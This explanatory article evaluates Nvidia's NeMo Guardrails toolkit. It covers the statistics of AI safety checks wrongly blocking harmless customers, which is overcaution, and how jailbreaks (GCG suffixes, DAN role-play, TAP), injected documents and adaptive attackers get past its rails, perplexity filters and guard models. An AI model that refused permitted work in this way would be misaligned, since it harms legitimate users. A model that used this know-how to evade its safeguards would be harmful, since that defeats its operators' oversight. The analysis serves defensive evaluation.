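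According to the Financial Times, Robust Intelligence advised its clients to avoid the product. After the newspaper asked for comment, Nvidia told Robust Intelligence that it had fixed one of the root causes and planned to deal with the other issues in later releases. Jonathan Cohen, the Nvidia vice president who had presented the toolkit at its launch, called it a "starting point" and said the tests had identified further steps a developer would need to take before putting an application into production. He would not say how many businesses were using it, but said Nvidia had received no other reports of it misbehaving.

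### Keeping private data away from the model

Based on its third experiment, Robust Intelligence recommended that companies remove personal data from the documents an assistant can read, or disconnect the assistant from those documents. A rail that checks the assistant's answers has to recognise a secret in whatever form the model presents it, and a user can ask the model to change the form. Robust Intelligence expected this problem to get worse as models improved, because a more capable model would carry out such requests more accurately.

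The general principle is the trust boundary, a line beyond which software stops assuming that what it receives is safe. When a logged-in customer asks the bank's assistant for her balance, the bank's ordinary account software should check who she is and give the model only her balance. Then a jailbreak that defeats every rail still can't reveal another customer's account information, because the model never received it.

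Nvidia gives much the same advice. The "Golden Rule" in its *Security Guidelines for LLM Integrations* is to treat the model as a web browser under the user's complete control and everything it writes as untrusted. Nvidia's older *Security Guidelines* tell developers to keep passwords and access keys out of the model's reach. In its current answers to common security questions, Nvidia says the application that owns the data should control who may see what.

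Robust Intelligence's commercial interest does little to weaken this argument, since the company applied it to firewalls like its own as well as to Nvidia's rails. The argument does limit what a bank can reasonably expect from either. A rail can catch an account number that an assistant quotes by accident, but the bank should not count on one to keep a determined user away from data the model can already see.

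### Nvidia's test of the input and output checks

Nvidia's *Release v0.3.0* announced a tool for testing the checks and gave initial results for two OpenAI models. Developers could run the same tests with their own models and prompts. The October paper has the fullest account of Nvidia's testing. Rebedea and colleagues took 100 harmful and 100 helpful prompts from two public collections by the AI company Anthropic. The harmful prompts came from an exercise in which people tried to get bad answers out of a language model. Each attempt had a score from 0 to 4 for how well it had worked, and the researchers chose from the attempts with the highest score.

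Every prompt went through the input check, then the model, then the output check. A refusal by the model itself also counted as a block.

| Model | Checks | Harmful prompts blocked | Helpful prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | none | 24% | 0% |
| text-davinci-003 | input | 87% | 3% |
| text-davinci-003 | input and output | 97% | 5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | none | 93% | 0% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | input and output | about 99% | 2% |

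The results for text-davinci-003 are the paper's best evidence for self-checks. Without a check, the model answered 76 of the 100 harmful prompts. When the system used an input check, in which the model judged each prompt before answering, it blocked 87. A model can evidently recognise as harmful many requests that it would otherwise answer.

The checks made much less difference for gpt-3.5-turbo. Its embedded rails already refused 93 of the prompts, so the improvement was about six prompts.

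Samples of 100 also leave a good deal of uncertainty. If a rail blocks 99 of 100 prompts, the true rate for prompts of the same kind could be somewhat higher or lower. A standard way to estimate the range is the Wilson interval. For an observed share *p* in a sample of *n*, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

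With *p* = 0.99 and *n* = 100, this gives a range from about 94.6% to 99.8%, so the rail could miss anywhere from about one in 500 harmful prompts to more than one in twenty.

The choice of prompts matters at least as much. In its documentation, Nvidia reports a June 2023 test that used the same two collections but drew the harmful prompts at random instead of taking the top-rated ones. The system blocked 80% of them with text-davinci-003 and 70% with gpt-3.5-turbo. A random draw includes attempts that had failed, and a checker might reasonably allow some of the milder ones. Nvidia also doesn't say there whether the model's own refusals counted. The 70% is well below the paper's 93% for gpt-3.5-turbo without any checks, so "99% of harmful prompts" applies only to one selection of prompts and one way of counting.

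### When harmful messages are rare

Half of the prompts in Nvidia's test were harmful, a far larger share than a bank would see. Among 100,000 messages of which 1,000 are harmful, the rates for gpt-3.5-turbo with both checks give 990 correct blocks and 1,980 mistaken ones, the same ratio as in the earlier example of a bank's daily messages. The share of blocks that are correct, known as the precision, is

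*hd* / (*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*),

where *h* is the harmful share of messages, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate. In Nvidia's test, with *h* at 0.5, precision was 98%. At the bank, with *h* at 0.01, it is 33%.

The checks look even worse when compared with an unprotected model. Without them, gpt-3.5-turbo would have refused 930 of the harmful messages and, going by Nvidia's test, none of the harmless ones. The checks therefore stop 60 more harmful messages but turn away 1,980 customers with proper questions, or 33 for each extra harmful message stopped. The trade-off is better for a model with weaker embedded rails. With text-davinci-003, the checks stop 730 more harmful messages and turn away 4,950 customers, or about seven for each.

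These numbers are based on two blocked prompts out of 100. The Wilson interval for that result runs from about 0.6% to 7%, so the number of wrongly blocked customers could be roughly 500 to 7,000. A bank would need to test thousands of its own harmless messages to narrow that range. It would also need to decide how serious a wrong block is, since asking a customer to rephrase a question is only a nuisance, but refusing to help someone report a fraud could lose them money.

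Nvidia later ran into the problem on real data. In January 2024 it tested the longer input prompt, with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as the judge, on ToxicChat, a public set of 10,165 messages, of which 730 were harmful. The check caught 85% of the harmful messages, but its precision was 0.16. It blocked about 620 messages correctly and 3,300 by mistake, a false positive rate of around 35%. Nvidia called this "overly defensive". The model, prompt and messages all differed from the paper's, so the test cannot isolate a cause, but some of the prompt's ten grounds for blocking a message are broad. For example, a rule against any message containing code will block many harmless ones.

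### Checking facts and catching inventions

Rebedea and colleagues tested the fact-checking rail using MS MARCO, a public collection of questions with correct answers and the passages that support them. They had text-davinci-003 rewrite correct answers into similar ones that the passage did not support, then tested the rail on equal numbers of both. They reported an overall accuracy of 80% for both OpenAI models, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

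In November 2023, Nvidia published a breakdown of the rail's mistakes by type, which an overall figure doesn't show. The breakdown was based on 100 supported and 100 unsupported answers, and Nvidia added Google's model in March 2024.

| Checker | Supported answers accepted | Unsupported answers caught | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 92% | 69% | 189 ms |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 76% | 89% | 435 ms |
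| text-davinci-003 | 70% | 93% | 272 ms |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 92% | 93% | 705 ms |
| AlignScore (large) | 87% | 90% | 46 ms |

The three OpenAI models have nearly the same overall accuracy but make different errors. A bank using text-davinci-003 as the checker would throw away three in ten correct answers, while one using gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would keep most of the correct answers but let through three in ten that its documents do not support. The October paper described gpt-3.5-turbo as better than text-davinci-003 at catching unsupported answers, but it was slightly worse in the November figures. With 100 answers of each kind, that four-point gap could easily be chance.

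AlignScore is a much smaller model trained specifically to judge whether a passage supports a statement. It beat all three OpenAI models on overall accuracy and took about a tenth of gpt-3.5-turbo's time, although its measured time excluded network delay. Nvidia's *Release v0.6.0* added it to the toolkit in December 2023 as a faster way to check facts.

These tests gave the checker one answer and a passage to compare it with. Robust Intelligence's phone assistant had to compare its answer with dozens of similar plans, so the two results do not contradict each other.

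The hallucination test was much smaller. The researchers wrote 20 questions with a false premise, such as when the undersea city in the Gulf of Mexico was established. A model passed if it recognised that the question had no answer, and the whole system passed if either the model or the rail flagged a problem. Text-davinci-003 passed none of the questions by itself and 70% with the rail. Gpt-3.5-turbo passed 65% by itself. Rebedea and colleagues give its result with the rail as 95% in the main text, but describe a gain of 25 points in the appendix, which makes 90%. The documentation also gives 90%, which is one question fewer than 95%.

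A bigger limitation is that none of the 20 questions had a correct answer, so a rail that flagged every answer as a possible invention would have scored 100%. The test therefore gives no false positive rate, and the bank couldn't use it to estimate how often the rail would cast doubt on a correct statement about the bank's opening hours. Customers are also less likely to ask about undersea cities than to ask sensible questions that the model can answer only in part.

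### Prompts from a file and attackers who adapt

People wrote the harmful prompts in Nvidia's test before the toolkit existed, to target a different model, so they could not have tailored the prompts to the rail. An attacker facing a live assistant can read a refusal, reword the message and try again.

Even repeating attempts blindly would help an attacker. Harang (2024), a security specialist at Nvidia, observed in the conference talk *Practical LLM Security* that a model picks its words partly at random, so with enough attempts even an unlikely output will eventually appear. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would have about an even chance of success within 69 attempts and a 63% chance within 100.

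Real attempts are not independent, though. A check that runs at temperature zero will usually give the same verdict on the same message, so resending it gains little. An attacker who learns from each refusal can succeed much more often than 1% of the time, and once a message works, other people can copy it. The detection rate is the share of a fixed list of prompts that the check caught, so it is a poor guide to the chance that a determined person will fail.

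Robust Intelligence's experiment with employee numbers illustrates the difference on a small scale. The first home-made rail worked on simple requests for the numbers, so it would have scored well on a test file of them. The researchers then twice looked for attacks the rail missed and rewrote it. Each time, the new version would have scored well on the previous round's attacks but still failed on the next round's.

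Robust Intelligence proposed some requirements that are hard to test with a fixed list of prompts. A rail should give the same verdict on the same message every time, and it should perform just as well when a user rewords a message without changing its meaning. It should also keep working throughout a conversation, even one that gradually drifts off topic. Nvidia's moderation test sent single prompts, so it could not have detected the jobs-report assistant's drift to the Franco-Prussian War.

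A fixed test still gives a rough idea of how a rail handles people who ask for something harmful and give up when the assistant refuses. These people may be most of those a bank has to worry about. A fixed test also lets a developer compare two prompts or two models on equal terms, which is hard with a human attacker who improves with practice.

### A model as judge of its own answers

At the launch, the analyst Dan Miller told TechTarget that using one language model to check another might seem strange but was inevitable. Self-checks can also have a model check its own output. Ayyamperumal and Ge (2024), of Carnegie Mellon University, called this a potential risk in *Current state of LLM Risks and AI Guardrails*, because other research had found models to be biased towards their own outputs. They did not test whether this bias affected the toolkit.

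The objection applies mainly to the checks that judge an answer. The input check judges the customer's words, so a model's preference for its own writing should not matter there. Nvidia's fact-checking results show no sign of the bias. Text-davinci-003 wrote the unsupported answers for the paper's test, and if the November test used the same method, the model caught 93% of its own fabrications, slightly more than gpt-3.5-turbo did. This is weak evidence, because Nvidia had asked for false answers, and the model had not presented them to a customer as true. A proper test would have each model judge its own ordinary answers and those of other models, but Nvidia has published no such comparison.

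A bank could avoid the problem by having a different model do the checking. That would also help with a related weakness. A self-check has to read the attacker's message, and a message that misleads the model when it answers may well mislead it again when it judges. Two different models are less likely to fail on the same message, although they still could.

Ayyamperumal and Ge also complained that the toolkit lacked cost controls, so a simple request could be far more expensive than the developer expected. The customer's single question does lead to six calls, because the input, output and fact-checking rails each add one to the three that an unscripted question can already take.

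Rebedea and colleagues at Nvidia advised developers not to rely on the toolkit alone and to test their rails thoroughly before putting an application into production. They also planned to supplement the prompts with more powerful models customised for some of the checks. In its current documentation, Nvidia suggests that developers whose model does not follow the self-check prompt reliably replace it with one trained for the purpose.

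## 2024: checks at five points of a conversation, and Colang 2.0

In the toolkit's first versions, developers ran a self-check by calling it from a Colang flow, so even those who only wanted to screen messages had to learn some Colang. Nvidia removed this requirement in version 0.6.0, released in December 2023, by letting developers declare input, output and retrieval rails explicitly. The library now has five types of rails, which act on the user's message (input), the course of the conversation (dialogue), documents (retrieval), tools (execution) and the answer (output).

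A rail's position limits what it can do. An input rail can stop a message before the bank pays for an answer, but it can't catch a made-up fee in the answer because the model hasn't written it yet.

### One question, five kinds of rail

Suppose a customer writes to a bank's assistant, "This is Ana Ruiz, ana.ruiz@example.com. I'm going to Japan in May. What will you charge me for taking out cash?" The assistant answers from the bank's documents and can look up a customer's account type.

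Input rails act first. According to the project's GitHub page, an input rail can alter a message or reject it, which ends the processing. Ana's question is harmless, so a self-check lets it through. Another rail replaces her name and email address with placeholders, which the later stages receive instead.

The dialogue rails run next, and the developer's flows determine whether the runtime calls an action, returns a prewritten reply or has the model write one. The bank's flow for this question calls an action that looks up Ana's account type, because the fee depends on it.

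Execution rails check what goes into a tool and what comes out. Such a rail could refuse a lookup for any account except the logged-in customer's, or strip the balance from the result when the assistant needs only the account type. The term is narrower now than in the 2023 paper, where it also covered the self-checks.

Next, the runtime searches the bank's documents and fetches a few passages, called chunks. A retrieval rail can alter a chunk or reject it, which keeps it out of the model's prompt. If the search returns the fee schedule and an internal memo about a complaint, the rail could drop the memo or mask the name of the employee it concerns.

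The model now writes an answer: "Your account pays 2% per withdrawal, and we refund the fee within 60 days." The refund isn't in the fee schedule, so a fact-checking rail should block the answer. An output rail can also edit an answer, for example by removing a card number.

Few applications need all five. According to Nvidia's *Guardrail Types*, input and output rails are the most common. The same page recommends retrieval and output rails for assistants that answer from documents, but lists jailbreak protection under input rails only. This leaves a gap, because an attacker can also put instructions in a document the assistant will read.

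The library's own retrieval rails do little to fill that gap. Of the 11 retrieval checks in Nvidia's *Rail Engine Support*, eight detect or mask personal data. The other three match text patterns, run a classifier, and look for bloated passages. A developer could use the pattern or classifier check against planted instructions, but would have to supply the patterns or choose a suitable classifier. The risk is small if a bank's assistant reads only documents written by the bank's staff, but much larger if it reads customers' emails.

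### What a bank can do in a settings file

Developers switch on most built-in rails by name in a file called config.yml. The file is in YAML, a plain-text format for settings that uses indentation to show which settings belong together. A bank could begin with this:

```yaml
models:
  - type: main
    engine: openai
    model: gpt-4o-mini

rails:
  input:
    flows:
      - mask sensitive data on input
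      - self check input
  retrieval:
    flows:
      - mask sensitive data on retrieval
  output:
    flows:
      - self check output

  config:
    sensitive_data_detection:
      input:
        entities:
          - PERSON
          - EMAIL_ADDRESS
      retrieval:
        entities:
          - PERSON
```

The rails run in the order listed. Masking comes before the self-check here so the model doing the checking doesn't receive Ana's name either. The masking rail uses Presidio, open-source software for finding personal data, and needs no language model. The self-checks need prompts, which go in a second YAML file.

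Each name under "flows" refers to a Colang flow that Nvidia has already written, so the bank uses Colang without writing any. By late 2026 the library had 34 such flows for input and 36 for output, many of which connect to other companies' safety products. If the developer lists no rails, the library simply forwards requests to the model.

A bank needs to write Colang to control the course of the conversation. The politics rule, the offer to block a lost card and the account lookup in Ana's case all require flows, which go in separate files ending in ".co". Any new actions go in a Python file. The bank can also use Colang to control when a check runs, for example by running the fact-checking rail only on questions about fees.

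Leaving out dialogue rules also saves money. With the settings above, an ordinary question takes three model calls, to check the message, answer it and check the answer. Dialogue rules can raise that to five, because an unscripted question then takes three calls to answer, plus the two checks. But without dialogue rules, the bank loses its fixed replies and has to rely on the model's instructions, or on a separate topic check, to keep the assistant on banking.

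### What was wrong with Colang 1.0

While Nvidia was making Colang optional for simple checks, it was also completely overhauling the language and its runtime for much more complicated applications. An early version of Colang 2.0 came with version 0.8 of the library, and Nvidia moved it to beta in version 0.9 in May 2024.

Nvidia's *Colang Guide* lists the faults of Colang 1.0. The language was mainly for text, with special constructions for what the user and the bot wrote, and had no good way to represent a voice, a gesture or an image. It couldn't run several actions or streams of behaviour at once, as an animated assistant must do to talk while changing its posture. It also had no formal description, and its runtime slowed down as events accumulated in long conversations.

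Most of this matters more for a game character than for a bank's chat window, but the restriction to one action at a time affected ordinary chatbots too. If a bank had two input checks that took half a second each, its customers waited one second. Nvidia's *What's Changed* calls the limitation "particularly troublesome" for developers who wanted to run input rails in parallel.

### Events, and flows that wait for them

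Colang 2.0 still treats a conversation as a series of events, but developers can now work with any event directly. The basic instruction is "match", which makes a flow wait until a particular event occurs:

```
match CardReported(status="lost")
```

According to Nvidia's *Event Generation & Matching*, the event must have the name and all the parameter values given in the instruction, but it can have other parameters too. If the bank's app sends a CardReported event with the status "lost" and the country "Japan", the flow continues. If the status is "stolen", the flow keeps waiting.

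Developers can combine events with "and" and "or", so a flow could wait for a customer either to type "yes" or to press a button. Colang groups "or" before "and" unless brackets show otherwise. This can confuse programmers because Python groups "and" first, and Nvidia modelled much of the new language on Python to make it easier to learn.

Several flows can wait at once. One might watch for political questions while another counts the seconds since the customer last wrote. A developer uses "await" to run a flow and wait for it to finish, and "start" to run it while the current flow continues. "Activate" also starts a flow, but the runtime restarts it each time it ends, according to Nvidia's *More on Flows*. A rule against politics needs "activate" because a customer may bring up politics more than once.

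Here is the bank's politics rule in Colang 2.0:

```
import core
import llm

flow main
  activate llm continuation
  activate politics

flow politics
  user asked about politics
  bot decline politics

flow user asked about politics
  user said "Which party should I vote for?"
    or user said "Is the president doing a good job?"
    or user said "Who do you think will win the election?"

flow bot decline politics
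  bot say "I can't discuss politics, but I can help with your accounts and cards."
```

Colang 2.0 drops the word "define" and makes everything a flow, including the canonical forms. By convention, flows for user actions use the past tense ("asked") and flows for bot actions use the imperative ("decline").

In Colang 2.0, the script starts at the flow called "main", the only one the runtime activates automatically. In Colang 1.0, every flow in the script was active. This gives developers more control, but if somebody at the bank deletes the line "activate politics", the rule stays in the file and never runs, which a lawyer reading the script could easily miss.

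The line "activate llm continuation" lets the runtime also match messages that resemble the examples, and has the language model answer any message that matches no flow. Without that line, "user said" requires an exact match, so the rule would stop only the three listed questions. In Nvidia's *Dialog Rails*, a script with the examples "hi" and "hello" responds to "hello there!" with its fixed greeting, while the model answers "how are you?". The rule therefore still depends on a judgement about what the customer meant, as it did in Colang 1.0.

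The two "import" lines load parts of a standard library, a collection of ready-made flows. The "core" part covers what users and bots say, and "llm" covers using a language model. Other parts cover timing, guardrails and animated characters.

Colang 2.0 also has a "generation operator", written as three dots, that has a model fill in part of a script while the script runs. Nvidia's *Input Rails* uses it to write a self-check in one line. The instruction after the dots asks whether the user's message is appropriate, and the model supplies "True" or "False". If the value is "False", the flow sends an apology and stops. The message goes straight into the instruction, so this check, like the original self-checks, is vulnerable to text written to mislead the model judging it.

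### Moving old scripts, and why few need to

Later in 2024, Nvidia added a migration tool in version 0.10 that converts a folder of Colang 1.0 scripts to Colang 2.0, for example by changing "define flow" to "flow" and "execute" to "await". It also marks the flows that need activating, so rules that ran by default should keep running. If the bank has switched on rails in config.yml, the tool creates a Colang file for them.

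The conversion tool searches for patterns in the text, so it can change something that only looks like an old command. Nvidia's *Migrating from Colang 1 to Colang 2* warns that the tool does not cover every case and tells developers to review the result by hand. If the tool fails to read or write a file, it logs the error and moves on to the next file. For a bank with dozens of rules, retesting each one would probably take longer than the conversion.

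In May 2024 Nvidia expected Colang 2.0 to leave beta and become the default in version 0.11. By November 2026 the library had reached version 0.24.1, but Colang 2.0 was still in beta and Colang 1.0 was still the default. To use Colang 2.0, developers have to set the version to "2.x" in config.yml.

| | Colang 1.0 | Colang 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | default | beta |
| Flows that run | all | those that the developer activates or calls |
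| Several actions at once | no | yes |
| Kinds of interaction | mainly text | text, voice, gestures and other events |
| Built-in input, output and retrieval rails | yes | yes |
| Log of which rails ran | yes | no |
| Nvidia's faster engine for checks | yes, without dialogue rules | no |

Nvidia's documentation is inconsistent about whether the built-in rails work fully in Colang 2.0. The *Colang Guide* still warns that they don't, which was true of the first beta. However, Nvidia announced support for them in version 0.10, and *Rail Engine Support*, which also covers the much newer engine, lists them as working in both versions of Colang.

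Nvidia hasn't explained the delay, but one practical reason for switching to Colang 2.0 has disappeared. According to Nvidia's *Engine Feature Support*, developers using Colang 1.0 can now run several input or output checks in parallel by changing a YAML setting. The faster engine accepts only Colang 1.0 configurations, so a bank that moves to Colang 2.0 has to stay on the original engine. Colang 2.0 still makes sense for a voice assistant or an animated character, but a bank with a text chatbot has little reason to adopt a beta.

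### A check that measures how odd a message looks

Self-checks cost a model call for every message. The library also offers a statistical check for jailbreaks that uses a much smaller model and never asks it for a verdict. The check measures perplexity, or how improbable a text looks to a language model. For a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*),

where *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to token *i* after reading the tokens before it. If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Ordinary English scores low because each word is fairly easy to predict, and a random string of characters scores very high. Nvidia uses GPT-2 Large, a model that OpenAI released in 2019.

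The check computes two quantities and blocks the message if either exceeds its threshold. Nvidia's *Jailbreak Protection* gives default values for both.

One quantity is the perplexity of the beginning and of the end of any message longer than 20 words, with a threshold of 1,845.65. It is meant to catch attacks in which a program searches for text that, when attached to a harmful request, makes a model comply. The best-known method is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). The program keeps whatever text works, even if it is meaningless, so the result usually looks like a jumble of code fragments and foreign words.

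Nvidia reports that this part of the check caught 49 of 50 GCG-style attacks, with a false positive rate of 0.04%. Nvidia set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among the same 50 attacks, so almost all of them were bound to be caught. The false positive rate is better evidence, since it shows that ordinary messages very rarely reach that threshold.

The other quantity is the message's length divided by its perplexity, with a threshold of 89.79. A message of 1,800 characters with a perplexity of 20 scores 90, just enough to be blocked. This part of the check catches long, fluent text, like the elaborate role-play stories people write to get a model to ignore its restrictions. Garbled text scores low because its perplexity is high.

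It does so poorly, detecting 31.19% of jailbreaks in Nvidia's test and blocking 7.44% of other messages. The threshold is the average score of the jailbreaks in the test, but a few very high scores pulled up that average, and half the jailbreaks scored below 47.32. A message that was not a jailbreak had the highest score overall, 3,418.62.

If a bank received 10,000 messages a day, of which 100 were jailbreaks, those rates would mean 31 correct blocks and about 737 mistaken ones. The real number of mistakes would probably be lower, because Nvidia found that some of the false positives were mislabelled and that many others resembled system prompts, which customers rarely send. Nvidia considers the check generally safe for simple question answering. A customer who pastes in a long, well-written letter of complaint could still trigger it, since 3,000 characters with a perplexity of 25 give a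 score of 120.

Perplexity measures how a message is written, not what it requests. A machine-made string stands out because no customer writes like that, but a jailbreak in good English doesn't, and if it is also short, it passes both parts of the check. Nvidia also warns of significantly more false positives on text that isn't English, including code, so a bank with many Spanish-speaking customers would need to test the check carefully or leave it off.

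Nvidia's *Use Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* presents the check as a fast, cheap alternative to the self-check on input. Given its 31% detection rate, running it before the self-check would be safer than using it as a replacement. Its speed depends on the hardware. In Nvidia's timings, averaged over ten prompts, the recommended set-up took 115 milliseconds with a graphics processor and 2,057 without one. The slower time is longer than all three model calls took together in Nvidia's example about the capital of France. Nvidia later added a trained classifier for the same job.

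### Scanning the ABC bot

In version 0.6.0, Nvidia merged its sample applications into one, the ABC bot, which answers employees' questions about a fictional company's policies and benefits. It then tested the bot with Garak, an open-source program that sends a model many known attacks and scores its replies.

Nvidia's *LLM Vulnerability Scanning* compares four versions of the bot. The first was the bare model, and the second had general instructions in its prompt. The third added dialogue rails that refuse unwanted topics, and the fourth added self-checks on input and output. The figures are the share of attacks each version resisted.

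| Type of attack | Bare model | Instructions | Plus dialogue rails | Plus self-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing text with slurs | 92.8% | 69.5% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Role-play jailbreaks ("DAN") | 27.3% | 40.7% | 61.3% | 52.7% |
| Requests in encoded text | 90.3% | 98.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Assorted prompt-injection tricks | 32.2% | 32.2% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Reproducing known malicious signatures | 4.0% | 97.3% | 100% | 100% |
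| Repeating training data | 76.8% | 85.7% | 89.6% | 100% |
| Bullying, quack medicine and similar | 85.0% | 81.9% | 86.5% | 94.4% |
| Writing malware | 50.2% | 92.2% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Inventing software packages | 97.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Prompts that invite toxic text | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Questions that invite false reasoning | 34.5% | 82.1% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Leaking data through web content | 92.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

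A simple average of the 12 categories rises from 65% for the bare model to 82% with instructions, 91% with dialogue rails and 93% with self-checks. The average is only a rough guide, because the categories contain different attacks and aren't equally important, but most of the improvement came from the instructions and the dialogue rails. An assistant that discusses only company policy will turn down a request for malware because it is off-topic, even if no check flags it as dangerous.

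The role-play jailbreaks were the hardest for the full set of rails, which stopped barely half of them. Resistance to these attacks fell by almost nine points when Nvidia added the self-checks, and Nvidia doesn't explain why. An extra check shouldn't make a bot easier to attack, so the drop may come from random variation between runs or from the way Garak scores a refusal.

The model was gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI released in September 2023, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a current model would do. Nvidia acknowledges that the experiment didn't examine whether the rails blocked legitimate requests, so there is no false positive rate. The documentation promises that analysis in "a subsequent release", and still did in 2026.

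In March 2026 Jeffrey Martin, an Nvidia employee, proposed replacing the table with results for a newer model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B (Martin, 2026, in *docs*). The new results came from a later version of Garak with many different attacks, and they gave a lower quartile for each category instead of an average, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

In Nvidia's preview of the revised *LLM Vulnerability Scanning*, the bot scored 100% in 14 of the 16 categories with all the rails on. These included the role-play jailbreaks, where the self-checks raised the score from 25% to 100%. The general instructions, however, appeared to do great harm. They lowered the score in 12 categories, and in one set of prompt-injection attacks it fell from 100% for the bare model to 10%. Instructions can make a bot more vulnerable, but such a large drop, which disappeared once the dialogue rails were on,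 could also mean that something was wrong with the set-up.

One of the two exceptions was a category of attempts to draw the bot into controversial topics, where the bot with all rails scored 47%. The other was TAP (tree of attacks with pruning), a method in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a request until another model complies. Garak used a stored set of these prompts, which read like ordinary prose, and the bot with all rails scored 11% on them. Even the bare model scored 100% on the garbled strings made with GCG.

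## January 2025: trained classifiers take over the safety checks

On 16 January 2025 Nvidia announced three models built only to check messages and answers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia releases microservices to safeguard AI agents* (2025). One looks for harmful content, one for changes of subject and one for jailbreaks. Version 0.11.1 of the library connected to all three. Nvidia named the models NemoGuard and packaged each as a NIM, a container that holds a model and the software to run it. The business licence cost $4,500 a year for each graphics processor, according to VentureBeat, but developers could try the models for free.

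Models trained to classify text as acceptable or unacceptable are called guard models. They do the same job as the 2023 self-checks, but they learned it from thousands of labelled examples, whereas a self-check relies on a general model's answer to a short question.

### Why a general model makes an expensive judge

A self-check runs a general-purpose model to produce a single word. The bank pays to run the whole model for every check, and the customer has to wait for the result. Kari Briski, an Nvidia vice president, told reporters at the launch that companies had been "applying larger LLMs to try and guardrail", VentureBeat reported. Nvidia argued that several small, specialised models would be faster and would close gaps left by one general policy. Two of the new models have 8 billion parameters each. The assistant they protected in Nvidia's own test had 70 billion, so a check with either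 model takes roughly a ninth as much computation per token as a self-check.

Safety checks that use a general model are also less stable. In Nvidia's 2023 tests, OpenAI models with similar overall accuracy made quite different mistakes on the same fact-checking prompt. If a bank uses a general model through an API, its safety check changes when the supplier updates the model. A guard model on the bank's own servers stays the same until the bank replaces it.

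Some evidence suggests that general models were also bad at the job, at least for jailbreaks. In *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, Galinkin and Sablotny (2024) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a jailbreak-checking prompt from an open-source security project. The model wrongly flagged 34% of the messages that weren't jailbreaks in ToxicChat, the public dataset Nvidia had already used to test its self-check. It wrongly flagged 72% of them in JailbreakHub, a collection of prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and similar sites. Both researchers work at Nvidia, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was already an old and cheap model. A stronger model would probably have done better, but it would also have cost more.

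### Content safety: a list of 23 categories

The content-safety model receives a fixed instruction, a numbered list of categories and the conversation. It returns a short structured verdict. Unlike the short self-check on output, the new model reads the customer's question together with the answer, and it labels both in one call. For the earlier exchange about a forged payslip, it should return something like this:

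```json
{
  "User Safety": "unsafe",
  "Response Safety": "unsafe",
  "Safety Categories": "Fraud/Deception, Criminal Planning/Confessions"
}
```

The categories let the application give the customer a reason for the refusal.

Nvidia started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a general model from Meta, and adapted it with a cheap method called LoRA. Ordinary training adjusts every number in a weight matrix *W*. LoRA leaves *W* alone and learns two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product it adds:

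*W*′ = *W* + (*α*/*r*)*BA*.

The rank *r* sets how thin the two LoRA matrices are. Nvidia used *r* = 16 and *α* = 32. At that rank, adapting a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

The training data come from *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025). Nvidia's researchers wanted a new dataset partly for legal reasons. WildGuard, one of the best open guard models, was trained mostly on text generated by GPT-4, which limits commercial use. The new set has 34,248 samples: 16,880 prompts alone and 17,368 prompts with answers. The researchers took the prompts from existing public collections, including one of jailbreaks. They had an early Mistral model write most of the answers because it complied with many harmful requests. This left too few refusals, so they had a Google model write 5,200.

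Twelve annotators, all living in the United States, labelled the conversations, with at least three labels for each. They chose from 12 core hazards, such as violence, threats and privacy, or marked a conversation "needs caution", which leaves the developer to decide whether to block it. If nothing fitted, they chose "other" and described the problem in their own words. The researchers sorted these descriptions into nine further categories, including fraud, malware and unauthorised advice. The model's list has 23 entries: the 12 core hazards, the nine added categories, "other" and "needs caution".

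The annotators agreed about 74% of the time. Some disagreement is unavoidable, since people differ over whether a question about tax avoidance is harmful, but it means the model was trained on labels that the annotators often disagreed about.

The annotators' labels also applied to whole conversations, so they didn't show whether the assistant's answer was safe. If a customer asks for help with fraud and the assistant refuses, for example, the conversation is unsafe but the answer is fine. Ghosh and colleagues therefore had three language models vote on the answers in every conversation that people had marked unsafe. Without the votes, the guard model's score for judging answers fell from 0.75 to 0.51 on one test and from 0.79 to 0.52 on another. Nvidia's announcement described the data as over 35,000 "human-annotated" samples, which overstates the human contribution, given the models' votes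 and the machine-written refusals.

The scores are F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate. Ghosh and colleagues tested the guard model on three public datasets that were not used to train it.

| Guard model | Prompts, OpenAI set | Prompts, WildGuard set | Answers, WildGuard set | Answers, XSTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, with topic data | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
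| WildGuard | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

The comparison with Llama Guard 3 is the most informative, since Meta built it on the same base model with its own private data. Nvidia's model scores higher, but the paper overstates the lead. It gives Llama Guard 3's average as 0.764, while the four published scores average 0.790, which cuts the lead from about five points to under three. WildGuard scores slightly higher than both, but two of the three test sets resemble its training data. Nvidia's model has the same kind of advantage on Nvidia's own test set, where it beats WildGuard by 0.87 to 0.82 on prompts.

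A bank can't tell from these scores how many customers the model would annoy by blocking harmless messages. On a test where half the messages are harmful, an F1 score of 0.81 could mean that the model catches 81% of the harmful messages and wrongly blocks 19% of the harmless ones, or that it catches 95% and wrongly blocks about 40%. Ghosh and colleagues suggest adding difficult but harmless examples to keep the model from blocking too many harmless messages.

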